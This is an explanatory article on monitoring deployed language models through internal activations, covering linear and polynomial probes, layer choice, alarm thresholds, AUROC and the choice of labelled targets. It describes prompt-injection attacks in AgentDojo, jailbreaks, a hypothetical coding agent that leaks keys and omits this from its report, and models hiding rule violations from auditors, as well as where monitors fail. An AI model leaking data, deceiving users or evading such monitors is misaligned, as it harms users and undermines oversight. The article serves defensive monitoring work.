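# Choosing which internal signals of an AI model to monitor in deployment

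## What can be read from a running model, and how does it become an alarm?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, works on those numbers in stages, and turns the result into the next piece of text. Activation monitoring means reading some of the intermediate numbers while the model serves users, to catch misuse by a user or misbehaviour by the model. It is one of several kinds of monitoring. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes their general purpose as preventing harm by detecting concerning behaviour and triggering an automated safeguard or a human review.

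Many monitors work on text alone. A second language model receives the conversation with an instruction, such as to decide whether the user wants help with a cyberattack, and its written answer is the signal. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares this approach with the other common one, in which a small classifier, or probe, takes the monitored model's internal numbers as input. Probes are attractive mostly because they are cheaper. They reuse numbers that the monitored model computes anyway (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026), whereas a second language model has to process the conversation afresh. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of serving the monitored model.

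### One request, from text to next word

Suppose a user types "How do I reset my router?" The software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that has several thousand entries in a large model. At this point, the vector for "router" is the same whether the user means a network device or a woodworking tool.

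The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, so "reset" can affect the vector for "router". The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add an update to the vector instead of replacing it, so each token has one running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The value of that vector for one token after one layer is an activation.

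After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the new token. A monitor can therefore read all the prompt's activations before the answer begins, while the answer's activations arrive one token at a time. Kramár and colleagues read only the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on blocking attempts to extract weapons-related information, describes a monitor that scores the answer as the model produces it.

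In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector produces 188,416 numbers for every token and about 188 million for a thousand-token conversation, too many to read by eye. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to a human reader as raw numbers.

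Strictly speaking, a model's activations hold no information that the text lacks. They follow from the tokens and the model's fixed weights, apart from small rounding differences between server configurations, which *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found harmless to probes that read the prompt. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes this as I(Y; A | O) = 0, where Y is the target (the property or event that the monitor should detect), A is the activation, and O is everything the model computed A from. Once a classifier has O, A adds no information about Y, so a text classifier of unlimited power could do at least as well as any probe.

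Real classifiers can extract only some of the information in their input, and a model's layers change how easy a given fact is to extract. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains more information than the picture, but a person deciding whether to run can use only the picture.

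### The signals on offer

The simplest signal to monitor is the activation at a single layer. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model. A team can also concatenate the activations from several layers into one longer vector, as Cunningham and colleagues do with every layer.

A monitor can use sparse-autoencoder features instead of the raw activation vector. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and its value for a given token is its weight in that sum. Researchers can often tell roughly what a feature represents by reading the passages where its value is high, which they can seldom do for a single number in the raw activation.

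Another signal, available at the end of the process, is the entropy of the next-token distribution. It measures how undecided the model's prediction is: H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all possible next tokens. If four tokens each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 97% and three others have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits.

The last candidate is distance from normal activations. The team collects activations from ordinary traffic, computes their average and their usual spread in each direction, and measures how far a new activation lies from the average in units of that spread. Neither this distance nor entropy requires examples of harm, which is useful when examples are scarce. But neither is specific to harm, so a harmless question in a rare dialect could raise both.

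### The linear probe

Most of the work on activation monitoring relies on a very simple classifier. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. For example, suppose the activation has three numbers, x = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), with weights w = (1.2, 0.4, 0.9) and b = −1.5. The products are 0.6, −0.4 and 1.8, which sum to 2.0. Adding b gives 0.5, and sigmoid(0.5) is about 0.62. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of numbers.

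To train the weights, the team runs labelled examples, some harmful and some not, through the language model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself does not change. It is safer to use the scores as a ranking than to read 0.62 as a 62% probability, because the scores depend on the mixture of examples in the training set, and live traffic has a different mixture.

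Alain and Bengio introduced these probes as a research tool for studying image classifiers rather than language models. They fitted a separate probe at each of many points in a network and measured how accurately each one identified the object in the picture. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers, with almost no increases in between. They compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure.

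Probes were first used for research and only later as safeguards. A 2024 workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, reported that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and that the two made uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to use both. Google DeepMind now uses probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, Anthropic says a probe-based system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. A deployed probe doesn't change the model's activations, but its output may affect the answer a user receives.

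### From activation to alarm

A probe that reads one token at a time gives each token its own score, but monitoring requires a single decision. The first step towards that decision is to combine the token scores into one score with an aggregation rule.

Suppose the prompt has two tokens. The token in the example above had a total of 0.5 before the sigmoid, which gives a score of 0.62. The other token has the activation (0.1, 1.0, −0.5), which gives a total of −1.43 and a score of 0.19. The prompt scores 0.62 if the rule is to take the highest score, and 0.39 if the rule is to average the totals and then apply the sigmoid. The monitor raises an alarm when the prompt's score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the highest-score rule raises an alarm on this prompt and the averaging rule does not, although the model, the probe and the text are the same.

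An alarm then needs a response. In Kramár and colleagues' set-up, a score above the threshold can trigger a misuse mitigation in place of the normal answer. Gao lists other responses for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The alarm may stop the agent's run, send the request to a further check or call in a person. The full chain is activation, token score, aggregated score, threshold, alarm, response. People choose everything in this chain except the probe's weights, which come from training.

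### Counting hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how a monitor behaves at a given threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that raise one. The ten requests below are invented. Some of the harmless ones involve defensive security work, because Kramár and colleagues identify the similarity between attack and defence as the main difficulty in this domain.

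| Request | Truth | Score | Alarm at 0.5? | Alarm at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware | harmful | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| Analyse a virus sample for a hospital | harmless | 0.85 | yes | no |
| Steal passwords from a named firm | harmful | 0.78 | yes | no |
| Hide a spying tool in an app | harmful | 0.61 | yes | no |
| Test my own server for weaknesses | harmless | 0.61 | yes | no |
| Explain how firewalls work | harmless | 0.40 | no | no |
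| Attack request disguised as a story | harmful | 0.35 | no | no |
| Fix a bug in a login page | harmless | 0.22 | no | no |
| Sort a spreadsheet | harmless | 0.15 | no | no |
| Suggest a soup recipe | harmless | 0.08 | no | no |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches three of the four harmful requests, a detection rate of 75%, and raises an alarm on two of the six harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false alarms, but the detection rate drops to 25%. Changing the threshold never raises one rate while lowering the other.

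Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, and the usual choice is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ that of a harmless one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The ransomware request outscores all six harmless requests, the password request outscores five, the spying tool outscores four and ties with one, and the disguised request outscores three. That makes 18.5 out of 24, or 0.77. A monitor that guessed at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

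AUROC is a fair summary of ranking, but an operator has to run the monitor at one threshold, usually one that keeps false alarms very low. Suppose the hospital's virus sample had scored 0.99 rather than 0.85. The AUROC would fall only from 0.77 to 0.73, but detection at zero false alarms would fall from 25% to 0%, because any threshold low enough to catch anything would also raise a false alarm.

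A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Gao found an example in an experiment with AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. A probe that predicted whether the agent would carry out the planted instruction reached an AUROC of 0.92. But at a threshold set in advance to allow a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so at least once. Gao's own protocol required 40 such cases, so this result is weak evidence about how probes perform in general.

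### Reading, acting and storing

A team monitoring a model can make three decisions separately: which signals to read, what to do when a score crosses the threshold, and what to keep afterwards. Accounts of monitoring tend to conflate these decisions, but published systems differ on all three.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI first checks most activity in its internal system with probes that read activations, but its largest reinforcement-learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) and its staff's use of the coding agent Codex skip the probes and go straight to a reviewer built on a language model.

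A monitor can flag a conversation without blocking it. In one of Anthropic's text-based monitors, Claude writes a short assessment after each response of whether the conversation involves harm. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that these assessments flag conversations for investigation and do not block anything. The choice of threshold depends partly on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm that triggers a refusal denies an innocent user the answer, while one that only triggers a further check uses a little extra computing. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a high probe score triggers a second classifier rather than an immediate refusal, so the threshold can be lower.

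A developer can monitor conversations without keeping them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a service in which business customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic runs automated checks for patterns across many requests. The resulting reports contain no prompts or responses.

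Activations make the storage decision harder because they are so large. At two bytes per number, the 46-layer model above produces about 377 kilobytes per token, or about 377 megabytes for a thousand-token conversation whose text would fit in a few kilobytes. A team can discard the activations once the probe has computed its score, and the running average that Cunningham and colleagues use requires keeping only one number between tokens. But a team that discards them can train a better probe on the same traffic later only if it has kept the text and runs the model over it again.

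## What should a signal stand for?

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so someone must first decide what the labels mean. That meaning is the probe's target, and it determines many later choices, including which layer and tokens to read, which text classifier makes a fair comparison, and what counts as a false alarm.

A team that chooses a signal before deciding what it should stand for can easily find something that a probe predicts well and then assume that it matters. For example, a probe could learn to recognise when a coding agent is handling passwords or access keys. Its AUROC might be close to 1, but coding agents handle keys routinely, and almost all of that work is harmless. Gao lists the target first among eight things that a team should fix in advance, and rules out renaming it after the results are in. A finding about one target applies to another only under an assumption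 that links the two, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

Gao names four kinds of target: a property of the input, a future behaviour, a property of the completed output, and a causal state. An intention to deceive would be an example of a causal state.

### One leak, four targets

Suppose a company fears that its coding agent will leak credentials. The agent works on code whose settings file contains an access key. It also reads web pages and can send files over the network. For each kind of target, the company would label the agent's runs by a different question:

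- Input: does the material that the agent has read contain an instruction to hand over the key?
- Future action: will the agent send the key outside the company?
- Finished output: does the text that the agent has written contain the key?
- State of the model: does the agent intend to deceive its user about the leak?

The four runs below are invented. In the last two, the key never appears in the agent's own text, because an upload command needs only the file's name.

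| What happens in the run | Input | Future action | Finished output | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web page tells the agent to post the key, and the agent ignores it | yes | no | no | no |
| The agent pastes the settings file into a public bug report by mistake | no | yes | yes | no |
| A web page tells the agent to upload the settings file; the agent does so and mentions it in its report | yes | yes | no | no |
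| The agent uploads the settings file unprompted and leaves this out of its report | no | yes | no | unclear |

No two columns match, so training one probe on each column would produce four different probes, even if all four read the same activations. A perfect input probe would raise an alarm on the first run, where nothing leaks, and miss two of the three leaks. A perfect output probe would catch only the bug report.

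The targets also differ in when a monitor can check for them and what the company can still do afterwards. A monitor for hostile instructions can check as soon as the web page enters the agent's context, before the agent responds. If it finds any, the software can delete the page's text, withdraw access to the key or ask the user whether to continue. A monitor that predicts the leak can check at the same moment and again before every later step. Its alarm can stop the run or require a person to approve network access.

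A monitor can check a message for the key only after the agent has written it. If the software holds each message before sending it, an alarm can still block the leak. Otherwise the company can only cancel the key and find out who has seen it. An ordinary text search for the key is exact and takes almost no compute, so a probe would be useful only where the agent had disguised the key. An intention to deceive might be present at any point in the run, but an alarm about it does not identify an action to block, so the company can only suspend the agent and investigate.

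### Where the labels come from

People or models label an input by reading it. Cyber-security experts did this for Kramár and colleagues, labelling short attack prompts and hard negatives, which are harmless requests that closely resemble attacks. A second reader can check such labels, so they are fairly trustworthy when the harm is visible in the request, but sometimes it isn't. To test their probes on disguised attacks, Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as stories. The rewriting could have made a request harmless, so they used an automatic rater to confirm that the model's answer was harmful, which made the input's label depend on the output.

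To label a future action, researchers let the agent run and record what it does. In the AgentDojo experiment, Gao planned ten attempts at each case and labelled an attempt positive if the rest of the run carried out the planted instruction. Software can log that event, so this label is the most reliable of the four as a record of what happened. But in 31 of the 82 cases, the agent obeyed the planted instruction on some attempts and not on others, so even an excellent probe may be able to estimate only the probability that the agent will obey. The labels also apply only to one agent with one set of tools and settings, and they take many runs to collect: the experiment's 38 positive cases took 1,190 planned runs.

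If a signal stands for something about the finished output, a person or a model has to judge the text against a rule. When Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack their safeguards, language models wrote a marking scheme for each forbidden question and graded the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half the marks of an answer from an unprotected model. The judge sees the whole text, so it doesn't have to guess what the model will do. But the halfway threshold is a convention, and a different threshold would change which answers count as harmful.

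Nobody can observe an intention directly, so labels for a state of the model rest on inference. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses several existing deception datasets, including MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. MASK includes prompts meant to elicit what the model believes and prompts that push it to answer differently, and a change from a true answer to a false one counts as dishonest. This is a sensible test, but it assumes that the unpressured answer reveals a belief and that the change is an attempt to mislead. A probe trained on such labels might detect only the pressure. Gao says explicitly that good probe performance does not establish hidden intent, and the last run in the table above would remain "unclear" even with a complete log of the agent's actions.

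### What published monitors read

Kramár and colleagues chose a signal that stands for a property of the input. Their probes read only the prompt, so an alarm can prevent the whole answer. But some attacks become apparent only late. The probe they selected for further experiments missed about 9% of short attacks but 26% of synthetic conversations that began innocently and turned malicious over several turns. They did not study whether a monitor could flag a response partway through.

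Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, and the second had no access to the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt first and then uses it as context to assess the answer, a batch of tokens at a time. They made the change because an answer can look harmless alone but harmful when read with the prompt.

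The researchers tested this idea with text classifiers before they turned to probes. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old design (0.019 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one (0.009 per thousand). The argument for context is stronger than this evidence. If the two designs were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about one time in four. The classifiers were also guarding different Claude models.

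Their probe has to give a score at every token, but each of its training labels covers a complete exchange and records whether it contains harmful content that calls for a refusal. Because the opening of a harmful answer may be harmless, the training method allows the probe to score it as harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful. However, if the alarm comes late, the user may already have read part of the answer.

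Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the probe's readings as something like "Claude's gut intuitions", which is more than the labels support. The labels concern the content of the exchange, so the probe has learned to predict a property of the output in context. Establishing whether the model also regards that content as harmful, in any useful sense of "regards", would require different labels, because that is a claim about the model's state.

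Research on agents more often tries to predict what the model will do. Gao reads the internal signals of AgentDojo agents at the first request after a planted instruction arrives, and those of web-browsing agents before each browser action to predict whether the task will fail. The same paper also covers the simpler case of refusal, using a probe on the small model Llama-3.2-3B to predict whether it will refuse before it starts its reply. At a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the probe caught 72% of refusals, against 61% for a comparison that used the text and forecasts from a larger model. On a subset of requests that did not appear in the training data, the probe caught 71%. Refusal is easy to label because the reply follows at once, but it does little harm, and success in predicting it does not carry over to predicting a leak.

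### Stakes as a stand-in for harm

When harm is hard to label, a team may instead monitor something that is easier to label and tends to occur with harm. McKenzie and colleagues chose to monitor whether an interaction is high-stakes, meaning that the context indicates the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. One example is a user asking a chatbot for medical or investment advice.

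Their training data are synthetic. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, it relied on giveaway words. So they had it write pairs of situations with the same topic and kind of user but different stakes. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is discharging untreated waste into the sea, while another teacher's class is losing interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message that somebody in each situation might send, varying the tone, length, style and language. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the team discarded messages rated from 4 to 7 and any that GPT-4o rated with low confidence. A classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. The team used it to find words that gave away the stakes, such as "crisis" and "minor", and removed the examples that depended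 on them most. The final dataset has about 8,000 messages.

The probe reads layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers and learns how much weight to give each token. The team tested it on six existing datasets, including requests to chatbots, medical reports, mental-health posts and conversations in which a model uses tools. GPT-4o labelled these too. The team again dropped the ambiguous cases and balanced each dataset so that half of it was high-stakes. Live traffic has more ambiguous cases and is less evenly split.

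The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 across the six other datasets, which is a better guide to its performance on data unlike its training set. The strongest comparison was Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to classify each conversation as high- or low-stakes. The paper gives the prompted model's average AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, both higher than the probe's. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe detected about 43% of high-stakes cases and the prompted model about 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where false alarms directly affect users. They see the probe as a first filter, which could run at a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40% and use about a millionth of the computation.

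In their summary of the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that training the probe on 32 additional labelled examples from the target data raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 examples raised it above 0.97, higher than the prompted model. These averages cover only the four datasets that had enough examples to spare some for training. Half of the added examples were high-stakes, so a team would have to find 16 such cases for the smaller set and 128 for the larger. The researchers did not give the competing text classifiers the same extra training, so the result shows that examples from the target data help a probe, but not whether they would help the classifiers as much.

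All of these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o. As a check, the main contributors labelled 20 cases from each test dataset by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of cases and with each other on 78%. On a multilingual set of hostile prompts, where many cases depend on cultural knowledge, they agreed with each other only 58% of the time. So the GPT-4o labels are reasonable, but "high-stakes" is a loose concept even once the cases that GPT-4o found ambiguous are removed.

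It is also unclear how much the probe adds to a simple reading of the words. McKenzie and colleagues found that it far outperformed a word-statistics classifier trained on the same synthetic messages. Gao retested this, apparently on the medical part of the data, and found AUROCs of 0.940 for a word-based model, 0.945 for a probe and 0.957 for the two combined. With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, the three detected 38%, 50% and 64% of high-stakes cases, each with false alarms on under 1% of low-stakes cases. The probe does add something there, but vocabulary alone gave much of the ranking, and vocabulary could be a shortcut (a feature that correlates with the target in the test data but is not the target).

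Even a perfect stakes probe would be an imperfect harm probe. One of the high-stakes training examples is a complaint about negligence at a construction site. The danger is real, but the person writing is trying to stop it. In the other direction, a request can be harmful without being high-stakes. Suppose, to pick a number, that 60% of harmful requests are high-stakes and that the probe treats them like any other high-stakes request. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would then detect

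0.60 × 0.43 + 0.40 × 0.01 ≈ 0.26

of harmful requests, or 26%. The 43% is a detection rate for stakes, and no study in this group has measured the other factor, the share of harmful requests that are high-stakes.

To measure how stakes relate to deception, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of conversations in which Llama-3.3-70B had or had not been deceptive. In two of the datasets, deception rose with the stakes. In MASK and a role-playing dataset there was no clear relation, although in MASK the model was under more pressure when the stakes were higher. In another dataset, where the model could admit a possible rule violation to an auditor or hide it, the model reported the violation more often as the stakes rose. In that dataset, a monitor that sent only high-stakes conversations to an auditor would miss the conversations in which the model was most likely to hide a violation.

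A conversation does not always reveal what is at stake. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of an agent that supplies share prices to a trading firm. A request for a price looks routine, and only someone who knew what the firm would do with the answer could tell that a mistake would be costly. A stakes alarm shows that the conversation resembles ones in which an error would matter, which is a reason to look more closely. The researchers say that in real use the alarm would flag an input for further processing.

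### What an alarm allows

The response to an alarm has to fit what the alarm is evidence of. Refusing every high-stakes request would turn away people with urgent medical questions, so an alarm for high stakes justifies little more than a second check or a more careful answer. An alarm that a request seeks help with a cyberattack can justify withholding the answer if its false-alarm rate is very low. A system can send far more requests to a second check than it could reasonably refuse. In an early two-stage system built from text classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues let the first classifier send about 10% of traffic to the second.

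Acting on an accurate alarm can also make things worse. Gao cites earlier research in which a critic, a model that judges an agent's progress, had an AUROC of 0.94 but could still reduce the agent's success when its judgements triggered interventions. Gao's own experiments did not measure whether stopping an agent helped. In the credentials example, halting a run midway might leave the company's code half-changed, so the company would have to test the effects of halting as well as the probe.

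If a team cannot name any response to a signal, it has little reason to read that signal live. A live reading gives software or a person time to respond before the model answers or the agent acts, which is useful only if one of them will use that time. The team could instead keep the text, run the model over a sample of it later and compute the same scores. A service that does not keep its customers' text is an exception, because it cannot compute the scores later. Even there, somebody should be able to say how the scores will be used, such as how large a rise in the weekly count of alarms would start an investigation.

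## Which internal signals carry the most information about the target?

Once a team has chosen a target, it can compare signals by how well each one predicts it. One layer's activation cannot contain more information about the target than all the layers together, and sparse-autoencoder features cannot contain more than the activation they are computed from. But how much a classifier can extract from a signal matters more than how much the signal contains. That depends on how many labelled examples the team has and how well the classifier generalizes to different traffic.

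### One layer or all of them

Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on different numbers of layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons-related information. They set each probe's threshold so that it would trigger refusals in 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and the probe never raised an alarm while the model was writing it. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe on all layers, and every probe on fewer layers did worse.

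A linear probe on all layers is a sum of one-layer scores:

total = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_L·x_L + b,

where x₁ is the activation at the first layer, w₁ its weights, and L the number of layers. Such a probe can therefore add up weak evidence from different stages of the computation. One layer might register the name of a chemical, for instance, and a later one that the passage is giving instructions.

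The drawback of a probe on all layers is that it can fit more of the chance patterns in its training data, because it has more weights (46 times as many as a single-layer probe in the example above). Cunningham and colleagues had so many examples that training on more than about a quarter of them brought no improvement. A team with a few hundred labelled examples can't assume it would get the same result. Cunningham and colleagues' probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

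Kramár and colleagues read one middle layer of Gemini. Their main experiments compare probe designs at that layer and do not vary the layer itself, so their use of one layer is not evidence against reading more. Comparing error rates from Google DeepMind and Anthropic can't show whether reading more layers works better either, because Google DeepMind's target is attack prompts and Anthropic's is harmful exchanges.

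For a team that reads only one layer, the evidence favours one in the middle of the model or somewhat later. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing found that a layer about three-quarters of the way through a version of GPT-4o worked best. The stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues reads a layer about 40% of the way through. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared two layers in each of four models, and the earlier layer did better on validation data in all four.

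The final layer is seldom the best layer to probe in a language model, although it was in Alain and Bengio's image networks. A plausible reason is that an image network's last layers compute the same label that the probe predicts, while a language model's last layers compute a prediction of the next token.

### Errors in tool calls

The broadest comparison of layers and model sizes is *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), in which Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues trained probes to detect mistakes in tool calls. These are the structured commands an agent uses to run a program or query a database. For example, an agent might ask a weather service about the wrong city. The call would run normally, so an ordinary log might show no error.

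The researchers gave 18 open-weight models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, 750 tasks each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. An automatic checker labelled every call as correct or as one of six kinds of error. After dropping the models that made too many mistakes, the researchers saved the activation of each call's last token at every fifth layer and trained a separate linear probe on each of these layers.

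Most AUROCs were above 0.80. They peaked in the middle to late layers and were about 0.06 higher on average for the 70-billion-parameter models than for those with about 8 billion. But at a threshold that detected 90% of the errors, probes on the later layers of the 70-billion-parameter models falsely flagged about 34% of correct calls, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between models. For the smaller models, the rate was 50% to 60%.

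Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models, made about 105 errors per 1,000 calls. At the average false-alarm rate for models of its size, a probe set to detect 90% of errors would catch about 95 of them and also flag about 300 of the 895 correct calls. That might be acceptable if each alarm only made the software check the call again, but not if it interrupted a person. These rates are rough. The test set for this model had 225 calls and only about 24 errors, so the threshold for 90% detection depended on two or three errors.

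Some of the AUROC may also come from recognizing the programming language. Llama-3.3-70B got 96% of the simple Python tasks right, but only 76% of the JavaScript tasks and 58% of the Java tasks. A classifier that ignored the activations and ranked every Java task as most likely to fail, then every JavaScript task, then every Python task, would have an AUROC of 0.78 on this model's 750 calls. Most of the probes did better, so they probably detected more than the language, but the study has no text baseline to show how much more.

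Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on three kinds of error and tested them on the other three. Many of the AUROCs stayed above 0.75, and the researchers conclude that the probes learned something general about incorrect calls. This is possible, but a probe that had learned which programming language has more errors could transfer in the same way.

Results for one model may not hold even for a close relative. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, while probes on Hermes-3, which other developers tuned for tool use from the same base model, had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.83. The Llama probes may have had an easier task, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got only 53% of its calls right and supplied an argument of the wrong type in 37% of its calls, which may be an easy mistake to recognise. Either way, a team that changes the model it serves should test its probes again.

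### More complicated probes

A linear probe can miss a target that depends on a combination of facts. Suppose one number in an activation is +1 when the user wants to switch something on and −1 when the user wants to switch it off, and another is +1 when the thing is a burglar alarm and −1 when it is a hidden spying app. The harmful requests are switching off the alarm and switching on the app. A linear probe's scores for these two requests always add up to the same amount as its scores for the two harmless ones, so it can't rank both harmful requests above both harmless ones. The product of the two numbers separates them, because it is −1 for both harmful requests and +1 for both harmless ones.

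A linear probe is enough, without such products, if an earlier layer of the monitored model has already combined the two facts into a single direction that represents harm.

Kramár and colleagues' best probes are non-linear, passing each activation through a small neural network before scoring it. On a weighted error that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, a typical training run scored 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over tokens and 0.025 for the best design. But the designs also differ in how they pool tokens, and that alone can have a large effect. The averaging linear probe missed 70% of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). A linear probe with a different pooling rule missed 3%, though with many more false alarms.

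The results of training non-linear probes are also less predictable because they depend on the random initial weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the resulting probe that did best on validation data. This reduced the error by 0.008 on average, much less than using a better design did.

Oldfield and colleagues provide a cleaner test of the probe's shape, because all their probes read the same average over tokens. They add products of activation numbers to the linear probe:

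total = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The first two terms of the polynomial make up an ordinary linear probe. The third term covers pairs of numbers in the activation, the fourth covers triples, and so on up to groups of five. An activation with 4,096 numbers has over 8 million pairs and 11 billion triples, too many to give each its own weight. The probe therefore learns 64 directions for each degree, measures the activation along each direction, raises each result to the power of that degree and takes a weighted sum.

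The polynomial is trained one degree at a time, starting with the linear probe. The probe's weights are then frozen while the second-degree term is trained to correct it, both are frozen while the third is trained, and so on. Evaluation can therefore stop after any term and still give a usable score, which lets a monitor use more compute on harder inputs.

Suppose the team sets the monitor to stop once a score is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If the linear part gives a total of 0.5, or a score of 0.62, the monitor continues to the second-degree term. If that adds 1.6, the total becomes 2.1 and the score 0.89, so the monitor stops. For an input with a first score of 0.03, it would stop after the linear part. With suitable cut-offs, this procedure often did about as well as the full polynomial while using few more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

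The gains over a linear probe were small on the main test, WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks. The measure was F1, a score out of 100 that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Model | Linear probe | Polynomial of degree five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
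| gpt-oss-20B | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The choice of data mattered more than the probe's shape. On validation examples drawn from the training set, the Gemma polynomial probe had an F1 of 98.34, almost ten points higher than on the test set.

The polynomial helped more on some other datasets. On ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts to a chatbot, it detected 82% of toxic prompts with a false-alarm rate of 8.0%, while the linear probe detected 79% with a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. These figures come from one layer of one model, and higher degrees did not always improve the result. Since the polynomial starts from a linear probe, a team can train the linear probe first and add higher-degree terms only if they help on held-out data.

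### Sparse-autoencoder features

There was good reason to expect sparse-autoencoder features to do better than raw activations. A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any accidental pattern in its training data. A probe restricted to a few features, each with a recognisable meaning, can fit fewer of these patterns, so it should hold up better on new data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this argument in 2025 and found the opposite. They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They used about 4,000 training prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested the probes on other datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included harmful-looking prompts with a harmless purpose, such as a request to repeat a text in capital letters.

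An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar test data, but did clearly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on its reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself, the AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary of features would not describe it concisely.

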